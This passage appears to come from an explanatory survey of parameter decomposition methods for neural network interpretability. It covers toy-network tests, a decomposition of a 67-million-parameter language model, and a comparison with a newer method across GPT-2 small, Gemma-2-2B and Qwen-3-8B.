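The method gives each component a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for each input. A value of 0 means that removing all or part of the component should leave the output unchanged, and a value of 1 means that the network needs all of it. Small additional networks learn to predict these values. During training, the method multiplies each component by a random number m between g and 1:

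W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + m_C u_C v_Cᵀ

One penalty grows if W′ gives a different output from W. Another, the sum of gᵖ over all components for a positive constant p, pushes the importance values towards zero. The sparsity of the decomposition on a given input is the number of components whose importance is above zero.

The random multipliers help when components cancel each other out. Suppose one component adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as important. An algorithm that always removes everything outside a circuit could wrongly discard both. In a reply to Drori's post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition suggests that pruning finds misleading circuits by exploiting such cancellations.

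### Toy networks with known parts

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* tests its method on small networks whose parts are largely known. One network stores five features in two units. The method used five of the 20 components available, one for each feature, and their directions matched the network's own almost perfectly. In a version with an added layer that copies its two inputs, the method used only two components for that layer.

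A harder case is a network that computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. The method split the incoming weights of these neurons into 100 components, one for each function. It split their outgoing weights into 50 components that were always active together, so the researchers count them as a single mechanism. The earlier method had found about 100 separate components in the outgoing weights. The researchers believe the newer result is correct, but they had not known beforehand which result to expect.

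The result also depends on the strength of the penalty on importance. When the penalty was too weak, a single feature used many components. When it was too strong, the importance values fell well below 1 and the outputs became less accurate. The right strength is easier to recognise in a toy network, where researchers know roughly what the components should be.

### Parameter decomposition in language models

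*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) was an intermediate step between toy networks and language models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues then decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their method tries random multipliers and also searches for the combination that damages the output most.

The decomposition had 38,912 components available, of which 9,972 were ever noticeably important. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1%, were important for each token. For example, one component mattered mainly for the word "it", while a pair that directs attention to recent words was important almost everywhere.

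In runs with half to four times as many components available, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, counted by a slightly different criterion. By contrast, the number of active latents in transcoders, which are close relatives of sparse autoencoders, grew roughly in line with the size of their dictionaries. The number of components in use is therefore less likely to be an artefact of how many the researchers made available.

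The 205 components only roughly reproduce the model, though. Keeping just the important components raised its prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training computation. The outputs also changed drastically when the search for damaging combinations ran for 160 steps instead of 20. Some components appeared to do two unrelated jobs, so even an accurate count of components could underestimate the number of mechanisms.

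In May 2026, the team's forum post, also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, described the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Later results on larger models were less encouraging. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied the approach to one weight matrix in each of three models. A language model then had to pick the odd one out of five examples, four in which a component was active and one from a different component. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

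| Model | Bushnaq and colleagues' method | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

Cao and colleagues connect each component to a sparse feature in the activations, similar to an autoencoder latent. They also train the components to reproduce the output of their own matrix, a more direct signal than the output of the whole network. To test editing in Qwen-3-8B, they removed the components most closely linked to a chosen feature and measured how much that feature changed compared with the others. The edit was 6.7 times as precise as removing random components, while edits with the older method were no better than random.

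The comparison may disadvantage the older method because Bushnaq and colleagues designed it to decompose a whole model at once. Cao and colleagues set the average number of active components to 32 in advance, so their results do not show how many components each matrix needs. They decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small together, but only individual matrices in the larger models.

Other researchers look for sparse circuits in dense models more directly. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) breaks each weight matrix into two sparse ones and searches for circuits in them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that circuits made of ordinary neurons in dense language models are as sparse as those made of autoencoder latents. If this holds widely, researchers may be able to find sparse circuits in dense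 models without retraining them or learning a new dictionary.
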